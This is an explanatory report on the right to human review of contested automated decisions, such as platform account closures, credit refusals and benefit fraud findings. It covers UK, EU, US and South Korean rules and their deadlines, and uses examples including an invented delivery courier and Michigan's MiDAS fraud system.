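# Human review of contested AI decisions: the right to it, its deadlines and its cost

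## How a challenge to an AI decision works

An automated decision is one that an AI or other automated system makes about a person without meaningful human involvement. The person affected can often challenge it by asking the organisation responsible to reconsider it. In the United Kingdom and the European Union, many such people have a legal right to human review, in which someone who can change the decision reconsiders it after the challenge. UK law calls this "human intervention".

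AI decisions are now made in most places where an organisation has to judge many people quickly. Lenders use automated systems to refuse credit, benefit agencies to pick out claims that look fraudulent, and health insurers to decide which treatments to pay for. Employers use them to turn down applicants. *Meaningful human involvement*, a study of hiring by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff in which 37% automated rejections entirely. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use algorithms to hire these workers, set their pay and dismiss them. Social networks automatically remove posts and close accounts, and companies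 that sell access to AI models ban customers when a misuse filter flags them. In several of these fields a member of staff signs off some of the results, so it can be disputed whether the decision was automated at all.

An invented case illustrates the procedure. Nadia delivers restaurant meals by bicycle in Leeds for an app that pays partly by time. One morning she cannot log in. A fraud-detection system closed her account overnight because nineteen of her deliveries in three weeks took much longer than the app estimated. Real platforms treat such delays as a sign of cheating. Uber's *Understanding why drivers and couriers can lose access to their accounts* lists "time-on-trip fraud", a pattern of trips much slower than GPS estimates and other local deliveries would suggest, and also includes unjustified delay in marking an order as delivered. Nadia handed over all nineteen meals on time,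 but she did so in tower blocks where her phone had no signal, so the app logged each delivery only when she was back on the street.

The Star's *They were deactivated from delivering their finances were devastated* (2025) describes two American delivery workers whom Uber mistakenly cut off for fraud, citing "a pattern of unusual behavior". One of their customers confirmed that she just ordered from Dunkin' often. Uber reviewed the cases again and reinstated both workers.

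### A person before the decision, or a person after it

The UK right to human intervention covers only significant decisions that are solely automated, so Nadia's right to a review depends on how the decision to close her account was made. *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), distinguishes human involvement, the part a person plays in making the original decision, from human intervention, which happens afterwards at the affected person's request. If a member of staff with the power to disagree had weighed Nadia's record before the closure, the right would not cover the decision.

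Clicking to approve an AI's output does not in itself count as human involvement. The ICO gives the example of a hiring tool that marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but in practice reads the green candidates and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those red rejections as solely automated. Most of the employers it dealt with believed that their tools merely supported a human decision, but the evidence it saw suggested otherwise. The mistake is convenient for employers, because an organisation that believes it has human involvement also believes it doesn't have to offer anyone a human review.

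The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a platform worker's account, and the worker may still request a review afterwards. Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that all but four member states missed the deadline of 2 December 2026 for writing the directive into national law, so much of this has yet to take effect.

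The ICO does not accept a platform's random spot checks of account closures as human intervention, because the right belongs to the affected person, who exercises it after learning of the decision, and someone in Nadia's position cannot trigger a spot check. If staff check two closures in every hundred, hers will probably not be among them. Even if it is, the checker sees the same nineteen late deliveries that the system used and hears nothing about the phone. Sampling might usefully show that the system closes too many accounts in districts full of tower blocks, but that would not reopen Nadia's account.

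### Notice

The procedure begins with a message, which should contain what the ICO calls decision-specific information: which factors counted, whether data from another company played a part, and how to challenge the result. A general description of the system, like those in privacy policies, is not enough. Just Eat, the food-delivery company, sends couriers an email with the reason for the removal and the period in which the behaviour occurred. A useful email to Nadia would list the nineteen deliveries with their recorded times, because she would not know what to deny if it mentioned only "fraudulent activity".

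Some people get little explanation when they lose an account. Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost her Facebook and Instagram accounts in September 2026. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), drawing on Canadian press reports, says that Meta, which owns both platforms, never told her which rule she had broken. Meta explained only that the Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules".

Companies sometimes have a reason to explain a decision vaguely. Huang and Grote (2026) concede in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that people who understand how a model reaches its results can adjust their behaviour to get the result they want, and a fraud team has reason to worry about this. But that is a stronger reason to withhold the system's thresholds than to withhold from a courier which deliveries she is accused of dragging out.

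### Challenge

Nadia now has to say whether she wants to contest the closure as wrong or find out what she would have to change to get a better result next time, which researchers call recourse. Huang and Grote distinguish the two by time, since contesting aims to change a past decision and recourse a future one. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish them by their starting points. Someone who seeks recourse accepts that the decision was correct and tries to change both the facts and the decision, as when a refused borrower pays off old debts and applies again. Someone who contests argues that the facts already supported her and that the decision should be changed to match them.

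A request for recourse and a challenge call for different information. A rejected job applicant who wants recourse needs to know what she can change, such as by doing one more internship. To contest the decision, she may need to know whether the result would have been different had she been of another race or age, which she cannot change and the employer should not have considered. Huang and Grote conclude that no single explanation can be relied on to serve both purposes. They add that recourse is cooperative, whereas a person who contests a decision is looking for an error that the organisation may prefer she did not find. A platform that answers Nadia's challenge by advising her to mark her deliveries promptly has treated it as a request for recourse.

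Nadia's larger difficulty is that she cannot see the data. Huang and Grote describe a mortgage applicant, Aisha, whom a bank's system refuses on the grounds that her debts are too high for her income. The refusal might be due to a clerical error, an outdated record or a faulty formula. An explanation such as "you would have been approved if your ratio had been below x" exposes the error only if it happens to mention the right figure and Aisha calculates her ratio herself. They suggest it would be simpler for the bank to show her the record and ask whether it is correct. It would likewise be simpler to show Nadia her recorded delivery times and ask whether they are correct.

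The time to assemble all this may be short. Just Eat gives couriers four weeks from the removal to make a request and treats later requests as invalid.

### Sorting

The organisation first decides which challenges to consider. Uber offers a review of removals that last more than seven days and that the courier cannot fix alone, except in the most serious cases. Just Eat warns couriers that a form with mistakes or too little evidence will probably get no reply. This is the stage where a challenge can most easily be dropped without anyone considering it. According to SmarterArticles, Ault pressed the appeal button and learned within minutes that her case was closed and that she could not appeal again. It seems unlikely that a person read her appeal in that time. Afterwards, she could find only chatbots to talk to.

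Huang and Grote distinguish two standards for a challenger's evidence. Under a triggering standard, the evidence need only show a serious possibility of error, which is enough to start a review. Under an overturn standard, it must be enough to reverse the decision. A screenshot from Nadia's phone company showing poor coverage at six of the nineteen addresses plainly meets the triggering standard. It does not prove that she handed over the food on time, and she may be unable to prove that until someone at the platform opens the location data. Some filter is reasonable, since people who did cheat can also submit challenges. But an organisation that demands "sufficient" evidence before it will reply at all risks applying the overturn standard at this stage, which would shut out anyone who doesn't already have proof.

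### Reconsideration

A reviewer with the authority to reopen the account now looks at the case. The ICO expects the reviewer to consider both the data the system used and anything the challenger has sent in. A reviewer who sees the fraud score and nineteen late deliveries and presses "confirm" without weighing the case has carried out a token review, also known as rubber-stamping.

What ought to change the reviewer's mind? Freiesleben and colleagues give a formal answer that is useful here because it keeps apart three things that people tend to run together. Suppose the system closes an account whenever the estimated probability of fraud exceeds a threshold τ. Then there is

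- the actual decision, which depends on the model's estimate p̂ from the recorded data x̃: close if p̂(x̃) > τ;
- the decision that the true data x would warrant, given the true probability p: close if p(x) > τ;
- the fact of the matter, y, which equals 1 if the courier cheated and 0 if she did not.

The closure can be wrong because it departs from the second or the third, and the paper identifies three kinds of relevant evidence.

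The simplest ground for a challenge is wrong data, and it is the one that applies to Nadia. If she can show that the recorded times are false, and that the system would have left her account open if it had used the true times, the platform can defend the closure only by casting doubt on its own model.

A decision can also be wrong because it overlooked relevant facts, even if the system's data was accurate and the decision was reasonable given that data. A student accused of cheating might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts that the detection software did not take into account. A courier might show that the lifts were out of order for three weeks.

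The remaining kind is disagreement between equally good models. Developers could usually have trained many models that perform about as well as the one they chose, and these can differ over a particular person. If 70 of 100 such models would close Nadia's account and 30 would not, a model picked from among them has at least a 30% chance (the smaller share) of getting her case wrong, assuming accurate data. Freiesleben and colleagues count this disagreement among the grounds for reversal. It seems more persuasive as a ground for starting a review, since the reviewer cannot tell from such a split which side is right.

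They are stricter about the explanations that software commonly generates, such as the smallest change that would have altered the result. An odd explanation shows at most that the model gets some cases similar to Nadia's wrong, and almost every model gets some cases wrong. That may be enough to start a review, but not to win it.

The reviewer can fail in two ways, and they pull against each other.

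| | The courier did not cheat | The courier cheated |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer upholds the closure** | Error: a wrong decision stands | Correct |
| **Reviewer reverses the closure** | Correct | Error: a right decision falls |

The first error, keeping an honest courier's account closed, deprives her of income. The second, reopening the account of a courier who cheated, harms the platform, its customers and its restaurants. A reviewer who requires more proof before reopening an account will reinstate fewer cheats but also keep out more honest couriers. Better evidence can reduce both errors, which is a reason to give the reviewer the location data and let Nadia comment on it. Even then, the reviewer seldom learns for certain whether a courier cheated, and so seldom knows whether the decision was correct.

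### Answer, and where to go next

The platform must generally answer Nadia's challenge within one month in the UK, or within two weeks under the EU directive for platform workers. Until then, she earns nothing from the app unless the platform grants interim relief, which suspends the closure of her account while the challenge is pending. If the platform refuses her challenge without giving reasons, she is no better off than she was after the first email. If it reopens the account but leaves the nineteen false times on file, the system may well close it again next month. The EU directive addresses this risk by requiring a platform whose decision infringed a worker's rights to correct the decision, or pay compensation if it cannot, and to take steps to prevent similar decisions, if necessary by changing the system or no longer using it.

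If the answer is no, Just Eat, for one, considers no further request, so a courier must look outside the company. In Britain, Nadia could complain to the Information Commission, which replaced the ICO on 30 September 2026, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). She might wait a long time. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reported that critics had accused the regulator that June of ignoring thousands of complaints under a new triage system, which was described as a "digital bin". She could also go to court. In the EU, national courts must be able to make a platform disclose relevant evidence, including confidential material, in disputes under the directive, a power that a courier filling in a form does not have. But a lawsuit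 over a few weeks of delivery pay is rarely worth bringing. Freiesleben and colleagues expect most such disputes to end in negotiation between the individual and the organisation, so for most people the organisation's own review is the only one they will get.

There are three views on how much of this procedure is worth having and who should carry it out. The first is that human review is an individual right, which an organisation owes to each person it has judged by machine. The second is that experts would do more good by checking whole systems than by reviewing individual decisions, because fewer people would then have anything to challenge. The third is that machines should handle most challenges, and human reviewers only those that machines cannot settle.

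## What the law requires and how long it allows

Nadia's right to have a person reconsider her case, and how long she must wait for an answer, depend on where she works, what the app decided and how much of the decision was automated. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its UK counterpart and South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act, the right applies only if no person took a meaningful part in the decision. Other laws cover particular kinds of decision, however the organisation made them. The EU's Digital Services Act covers restrictions that online platforms place on posts and accounts, the Platform Work Directive covers people who work through apps, and American health-insurance rules cover refusals to pay for treatment. California and Colorado have specific rules for automated decisions, which companies must follow from 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act gives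 affected people a right to an explanation but not to a review.

| Rule | Decisions covered | Human required? | Legal time limit | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 22 and 12(3) | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | Yes, on request, if the decision rests on contract or consent | One month | Two months |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | Yes, on request | One month | Two months |
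| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Platforms' restrictions on content, accounts and earnings, automated or not | Yes, at least as supervisor | None; "timely" | None |
| Digital Services Act, Article 21 | The same, before an out-of-court dispute body | Not expressly | 90 days | 90 days, if highly complex |
| Platform Work Directive, Articles 10 and 11 | Decisions about platform workers that automated systems take or support | Yes, for suspensions and closures | Two weeks | None |
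| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems | No; explanation only | None | None |
| California's automated-decision rules | Finance, housing, education, work and health care | Only if the company offers an appeal in place of an opt-out | 45 days | 45 days |
| Colorado's 2026 act | Adverse decisions that an automated system materially influenced | Yes, if commercially reasonable | None for the review | None |
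| US employer health plans (appeals) | Refusals of cover, automated or not | Yes, someone new to the case | 72 hours if urgent; 30 days before treatment; 60 days after it | None |
| US Medicare Advantage plans (appeals) | Refusals of treatment, automated or not | Yes, a physician on questions of medical necessity | 72 hours if urgent; otherwise 30 days | 14 days |
| South Korea, Article 37-2 | Fully automated decisions | Yes, in some cases | 30 days | Up to 60 days |

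### Decisions that a machine makes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. When it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards, but the GDPR does not specify that these must include human review. If a state agency automatically stops someone's benefits, that person may therefore have a weaker claim to human review than someone whose bank automatically refuses them a credit card.

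The word "solely" keeps the article narrow. In its December 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the EU closed one gap. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on the score. Without that ruling, a refused borrower might have had nobody to challenge, because the bank could attribute the decision to its staff and the agency could attribute it to the bank.

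On 5 February 2026, the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Rijo (2026) explains in *Data (Use and Access) Act* that the old article was in effect a prohibition. An organisation can now generally automate a significant decision if it provides safeguards. The ICO calls the result "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, and the government describes it as a "more permissive framework", as quoted in Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making*. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles do not apply retroactively.

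Stricter rules still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. They also apply when an organisation relies on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal basis that does not require it to weigh its interests against the individual's. Rijo lists crime prevention among the purposes this basis covers. If a platform relied on it to process Nadia's data for fraud detection, it could not let software alone decide to close her account. The platform could avoid this restriction by relying on another legal basis, such as its contract with her.

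The reform makes human review more important in the UK than in the EU. A refused borrower in Germany can argue that the bank should never have automated the decision. In most cases a borrower in Britain can no longer argue that, so she has to rely on her right to challenge the result.

Article 22C requires organisations to give people information about the decision and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. The ICO accepts in its draft guidance that people may do all three just by challenging a decision. The organisation usually has one month to respond. It can take two more if the request is complex or the person has made several, but it must tell the person about the extension and explain why within the first month.

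That guidance is not yet final. The regulator's consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and ICO's *Technology*, a list of guidance in development, gives "Winter 2026" as the publication date. ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still describes the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The one-month limit does not depend on the guidance because it is in the UK GDPR itself. The regulator could still change its account of how much a person must do before a decision stops being solely automated.

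Nadia can require the platform to correct inaccurate personal data about her, even if she has no right to human intervention because a member of staff was involved in closing her account. The right to correction, in Article 16 of both the EU and UK regulations, has the same one-month limit and applies however the decision was made. It might help her nearly as much as human intervention would, because she says nineteen recorded times are false. The platform would have to check those times, but it would not have to reopen her account even if it corrected them.

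### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The main change concerns automated decisions that are "necessary" for a contract. A bank whose staff could assess loan applications now has trouble showing that automation is necessary for a loan. Under the proposal, the bank could automate the decision "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise". The proposal would also change the opening of the article from a right not to be subject to automated decisions to a list of conditions under which an organisation may make them.

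The Council, which represents the member states' governments, has resisted the second change more than the first. Its first draft appeared to drop the Commission's changes to the structure of Article 22, and the digital-rights network EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council's later compromise of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again amends the article but begins with the individual's right. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* noted the same wording in the accompanying recital, an explanatory passage at the front of the law. On contracts, however, the recital seems to follow the Commission, because it lets an organisation automate a decision even if a human could also take it. If several automated methods would work equally well, the organisation should choose the least intrusive.

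The governments settled their negotiating position in October, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on the 21st. The wording on Article 22 may have changed between May and October. The European Parliament had not agreed on its own position by 22 October, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Negotiations among the three institutions cannot begin until it does, so the present Article 22 remains in force.

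The Commission's proposal and the Council's May text would both leave the right to human intervention in place. They would make it harder to object to automation itself, roughly as the UK has already done. If banks and platforms responded by automating more decisions, more people would qualify for a review, and organisations that adopted automation to save staff time would need some of that time for reviews.

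### Online platforms and platform workers

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act lets users complain to an online platform, free of charge, about the removal of a post, the suspension of an account or the loss of advertising income. This right applies whether a person or a machine made the decision, so it doesn't depend on what "solely automated" means. Only small platforms are exempt. The platform must handle the complaint in a "timely" and diligent manner and may not decide it solely by automated means. If Jasmine Ault had lived in the EU instead of Toronto, Meta could not lawfully have let software alone reject her appeal.

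Article 20 leaves some room for interpretation, since it requires decisions "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff". A platform might argue that an employee overseeing software that answers a thousand complaints meets that standard. The article also sets no specific deadline for a "timely" decision. A single deadline would suit the range of cases badly, because a candidate whose post disappears two days before an election needs an answer within hours, while someone contesting a deleted holiday video can wait. The UK's online-safety rules leave services to set their own deadlines.

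A user whose complaint the platform rejects or does not resolve can take it to an out-of-court dispute body, an independent organisation that a national regulator has certified under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act. The body has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in highly complex disputes, but its decision does not bind the platform.

People banned from an AI company's chatbot probably fall outside Article 20, which covers services that spread users' content to the public. A banned individual in the EU can still rely on Article 22 of the GDPR if the ban was solely automated and its effects were serious enough. Article 22 does not cover banned companies, because the GDPR protects only human beings.

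The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), gives couriers a stronger claim. It covers decisions that automated systems take "or support", so it still applies when a manager approves the software's recommendation. The platform must give written reasons for a suspension by the day it takes effect. It must also name a contact person with the training and authority to discuss the facts. A representative can request the review on the worker's behalf, and the platform must reply in writing with adequate reasons.

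The article headed "Human review" does not explicitly require a human to carry out the review. The preceding article requires a human to decide on suspensions and closures, but that rule applies to the original decision, so a platform could try to argue that software may answer the later challenge. National legislators should settle this when they write the directive into their own law.

The review right also excludes "business users", a term from a 2019 EU regulation that protects traders who reach consumers through online platforms. A platform might argue that a self-employed driver is a business user. If it succeeded, she would have to use the regulation's complaint system, which requires only that the platform deal with complaints within a reasonable time. The Commission wants to repeal the regulation through the Digital Omnibus, but the Council of the EU would keep its provisions on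 suspensions and complaints, partly because the Platform Work Directive refers to them.

Most couriers cannot yet use these rights in practice, because only four member states met the deadline for writing the directive into national law. A directive binds governments, so a courier elsewhere generally cannot enforce it against a private company until her country does so. The Commission can take late governments to court, but that takes years. In the meantime she can rely on the GDPR, which has a longer time limit and covers fewer decisions.

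### What the AI Act gives an affected person

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them, and requires the organisations that use them to assign competent staff to do so. High-risk systems include many tools for hiring, managing workers, assessing creditworthiness and awarding public benefits. None of these duties entitles a rejected applicant to have anyone look at her application again.

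Article 86 comes closest to giving individuals a remedy. If a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects a person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. She can also complain to a national market surveillance authority, which checks whether products comply with the law. Article 86 sets no deadline for the explanation. The explanation could still help her, because Article 86 covers decisions in which a human took part, and it may show whether that human's involvement was enough to defeat a claim under Article 22 of the GDPR.

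The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them because technical standards, official guidance and national authorities were not ready. The Council gave the amendment final approval in June 2026, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety legislation.

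Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so a lawyer could argue that it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only "high-risk" systems, and the provision that defines them is among those postponed. An organisation therefore has plausible grounds for refusing to explain a decision until December 2027.

### The United States and South Korea

The United States has no general federal right to human review. Federal credit law, for example, entitles a rejected applicant to the main reasons for the refusal within 30 days of a completed application, but not to a review of the decision.

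California comes closer. Its privacy regulator's rules cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in finance, housing, education, work and health care. A company that uses such technology must tell people beforehand and let them opt out. It can refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. It has 45 days to answer an appeal, or 90 with an extension. Companies can therefore choose whether to offer human review, and those that do may automate everyone's first decision. Further exceptions cover some systems for hiring and allocating work, so some people will get neither an opt-out nor an appeal. The underlying statute also exempts much of the data that banks and hospitals hold under federal privacy laws.

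Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The new version covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and insurance. After an adverse decision, the company has 30 days to explain the system's role. The person can correct wrong data and ask for a meaningful human review, which the company must provide to the extent commercially reasonable. A firm that makes ten thousand small decisions a day could argue that reviewing any of them by hand is commercially unreasonable, and its customers will not know whether that is right until the state's attorney general takes a position.

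American patients have much more exact deadlines, most of which predate the present use of AI. Under federal rules for employer health plans, a patient has 180 days to appeal against a refusal. The plan must answer within 72 hours if the case is urgent, within 30 days if the treatment has not yet happened and within 60 days if it has. The reviewer cannot be the person who made the first decision or that person's subordinate, and may not defer to that decision. If the refusal was based on a medical judgement, the reviewer must consult a health professional with suitable training. Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the public insurance scheme for older Americans, have similar limits on appeals. Since January 2026 they have also had to decide ordinary requests for advance approval within seven days.

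These limits vary with the harm that waiting does, but the GDPR's do not. Nadia, who has lost her income, faces the same one-month limit as someone refused a store card. The EU and UK regulations both require an answer "without undue delay" and within a month at most, so one could argue that a courier without pay should hear within days. But it is hard for her to prove that nine days is an undue delay, unlike a missed one-month deadline, which is easy to prove.

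Since March 2024, Article 37-2 of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act has let people refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties. The organisation must then either not apply the decision or have a person process the case again. If the decision rests on consent, a contract or a law, the person cannot refuse it but can ask for an explanation or a review. The organisation has 30 days to respond, and can take up to 60 more if it has good reason. The EU's GDPR resembles the Korean law, but it guarantees human intervention specifically when the decision rests on a contract or consent.

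### When the clock starts and what stops it

Under the GDPR and its UK counterpart, the one-month deadline runs from the day the organisation receives the request. Neither law prescribes a form or requires the person to cite an article, so a plain message asking for someone to look at the decision should be enough. Neither limits how long the person can wait before asking. Just Eat's four-week window is the company's own rule, and if a removal was solely automated, the courier probably keeps her statutory right after the window closes. Under the Digital Services Act, users have at least six months to ask, starting on the day the platform tells them of its decision.

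An organisation that reasonably doubts who is writing can ask for proof of identity. In the UK, the one-month deadline does not start running until that proof arrives. This is a sensible precaution against impostors, but it can hurt people whose accounts a platform has locked, because the account may be the easiest way to prove who they are. Under California's stricter rules, the company's 45 days start when it receives the request, however long it takes to verify the person's identity.

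Under European law, acknowledging a request does not stop the one-month deadline from running. Within that month, the organisation must report what it has done about the request or explain why it needs an extension. If it decides to do nothing, it must say so within the same month, give its reasons and mention the right to complain to the regulator.

The Platform Work Directive also sets a deadline for correcting decisions, which seems to run from the wrong date. A platform must reply to a request for review within two weeks of receiving it. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks "of the adoption of the decision", which on a natural reading means the original decision. If a platform suspends a courier on 1 March and she requests a review on 10 March, the reply is due by 24 March, but the correction was due by 15 March. Taken literally,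 the platform may already be in breach when it discovers the mistake. That would favour the worker if she later claimed compensation, though courts might well read the provision more leniently.

None of the European laws automatically suspends a decision while someone is challenging it. But US health plans must generally keep covering an approved course of treatment while a patient appeals a decision to end it early. This makes the length of the review matter less to the patient and more to the insurer, giving the insurer a reason to decide quickly.

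### When the deadline passes

Missing the deadline to reply does not reverse the decision under the GDPR or most of the other rules. If the platform never replies to Nadia, her account stays closed, and she has to start a new proceeding to challenge the closure.

The American health rules are an exception because a plan that delays loses control of the dispute. If a Medicare Advantage plan misses the deadline for an appeal, it must send the case to an independent reviewer, even if the patient doesn't ask. If an employer's plan fails to follow the required procedure, the patient can usually go to court without finishing the plan's internal appeals. When a European platform doesn't respond, its decision stays in force, and the main risk to the platform is that someone will complain and a regulator will act.

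Fines in the EU can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the EU's platform-work rules set the same ceiling for breaches of the review right. The UK's ceiling is £17.5 million or 4%, according to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026). Regulators sometimes use these powers. Rijo links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22, for example. Fines go to the state, so a person who wants money must claim compensation and show that the breach harmed her. For a late reply, that might mean proving that a prompt one would have restored her account. In California and Colorado, she has to rely on public authorities to enforce the rules on automated decisions.

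Most people who get no answer will therefore turn to a regulator, which can also be slow. If an EU data protection authority has not told a complainant about the progress or outcome of her complaint within three months, she can take the authority to court. Complaints against large platforms often cross borders, and those take longer. A new EU regulation, which applies only from April 2027, will generally give the lead authority 15 months for an investigation and up to 12 more for complex cases. A worker whose platform ignored its two-week deadline could wait more than two years for the authority to find that it did so.

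In Britain, organisations have had to run a complaints procedure for data protection since June 2026 and to acknowledge each complaint within 30 days. After that the regulator takes over, and Computer Weekly reports that it has handled complaints badly enough to draw threats of legal action. The Court of Appeal gave the regulator a good deal of freedom in 2023, when it held in a case brought by Ben Delo that the regulator need not reach a final determination on every complaint. If the regulator gives Nadia no news for three months, she can go to a tribunal, but the tribunal can only order it to get on with her complaint and cannot decide whether the platform was right. If the platform takes the full three months that an extension allows and then fails to answer, and the regulator uses up its own three, she will have been off the app for half a year before she can ask for that order.

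## The case for a right to human review

Defenders of a right to human review see delays like Nadia's as a reason to strengthen the right. They think an organisation owes people a review even if its system is usually correct. Most of their arguments are that a review does good, because it brings in facts the system lacked, exposes faults that affect other people and makes someone answer for the decision. They also argue that organisations owe people a human hearing out of respect, even if reviewers seldom change anything.

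### Facts the system never received

A fraud-detection system can use only the data that someone arranged for it to have. Nadia's app has no field for a lost phone signal. The platform could add one, but couriers have more innocent reasons for being late than any designer will think of. A person who hears Nadia's reason can consider the purpose of the fraud rule and see that the rule doesn't fit her case.

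In *Challenging the Machine*, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) base their proposals for American government agencies partly on this argument. They point out that software may not properly reflect the law it is supposed to apply. Lawfare's short summary of the proposals, also titled *Challenging the Machine*, gives the example of a disability benefit that depends on "medical necessity". The software considers a fixed set of factors, but applicants should be able to give a reviewer other evidence of necessity.

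Appeals against benefit decisions offer some support for a right to human review. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) notes that hearings often bring out facts that nobody had given the agency. Judges changed the agency's decision in 41% of cases in the year to September 2016, but the agency does not say how many of those changes resulted from new facts.

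This argument supports a right to be heard more strongly than a right to be heard by a person. Software can now read a typed explanation that a phone had no signal, so Nadia could in principle give her new facts to another machine. Defenders of human review reply that nobody can program in advance how much an unforeseen fact should matter, and that a reviewer needs the authority to depart from the usual rule. They may be right, but that depends on how well machines handle such cases.

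### Faults that affect many people

A clerk who misreads a form harms one applicant, but a programming mistake harms everyone it applies to. Landau and colleagues therefore value challenges as a way to find systemic errors. They want agencies to monitor the number and subject of challenges, because a high challenge rate may mean that the system needs redesigning.

The American legal scholar Danielle Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), gives a reason to think that without a right to human review, organisations will miss cases where they wrongly flag someone. Officials will study and fix the matching software if a terrorist slips past an airline watch list, but probably not if it matches a four-year-old to the list. Similarly, a delivery platform loses money on the cheats it misses, but an honest courier whose account it closes stops appearing in its data, and the courier has the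 strongest motive to report the mistake.

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide, without any real review, that people claiming benefits had committed fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system flagged 53,633 cases. The state later re-examined 22,427 of them, according to the Associated Press (2017), and found that 93% of those fraud findings were wrong.

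The agency then extended its review to every unappealed fraud finding from the period. Its parent body, the Talent Investment Agency, published the results in August 2017.

| Who made the original finding | Cases re-examined | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | About 70% |

WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reported about 44,000 reversals and $20.8 million in refunds. In most of these cases, the agency concluded that it had overpaid people but that they had not meant to deceive it. Wage records can reveal an overpayment, but they seldom show whether someone lied, and the agency had accused people of fraud without finding out whether they had.

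One faulty calculation accounted for many of the other reversals. Suppose a woman earned $3,900 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the remaining seven. The agency would spread her wages over all 13 weeks, so she appeared to be earning $300 a week while claiming to be out of work. In its interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency attributed 72% of its 6,872 reversals so far, or about 4,900 cases, to this practice. The US Department of Labor had disallowed it by then.

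Those 6,872 reversals came from about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part, according to Government Technology. Human involvement therefore did not stop the agency from applying the same bad rule thousands of times. Investigators' cases were reversed less often than the computer's, but the agency did not assign cases at random, so the investigators may not have caused the difference.

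Michigan is an awkward example for defenders of the right, because its claimants already had one. They could appeal and have a judge hear the case, but only 4,955 fraud cases, about 7% of the total, were settled that way. A right to review does little for people who don't know there is anything to challenge, and Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) says the state auditor found that the agency had failed to notify people properly in 2014, so they could not appeal in time.

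Few people appealed, but the auditor found that fraud findings were upheld in only 8% of the appeals. If the agency had tracked how often it lost, it could have suspected the system long before it re-examined 62,784 cases. But most of the people it repaid had never challenged anything. They got their money back because the state eventually checked every case, and a right that depends on individuals coming forward would not have helped them.

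### Someone to answer for the decision

If Nadia asks who decided to close her account, the manager can blame the software, and the software's supplier can blame the platform's data. The SCHUFA case raised a similar problem. A reviewer who has the power to decide differently and must give Nadia reasons cannot shift responsibility for the decision to anyone else.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) extends this into an argument about power. Abiri argues that accuracy alone does not make people accept an authority. They also want to know who makes the rules, hear reasons they can follow and have a way to contest the result. Abiri calls authority without these "governance by no one" and asks for a "credible second look", with an impartial reviewer, a published timetable and remedies that correct both the decision and the rule behind it.

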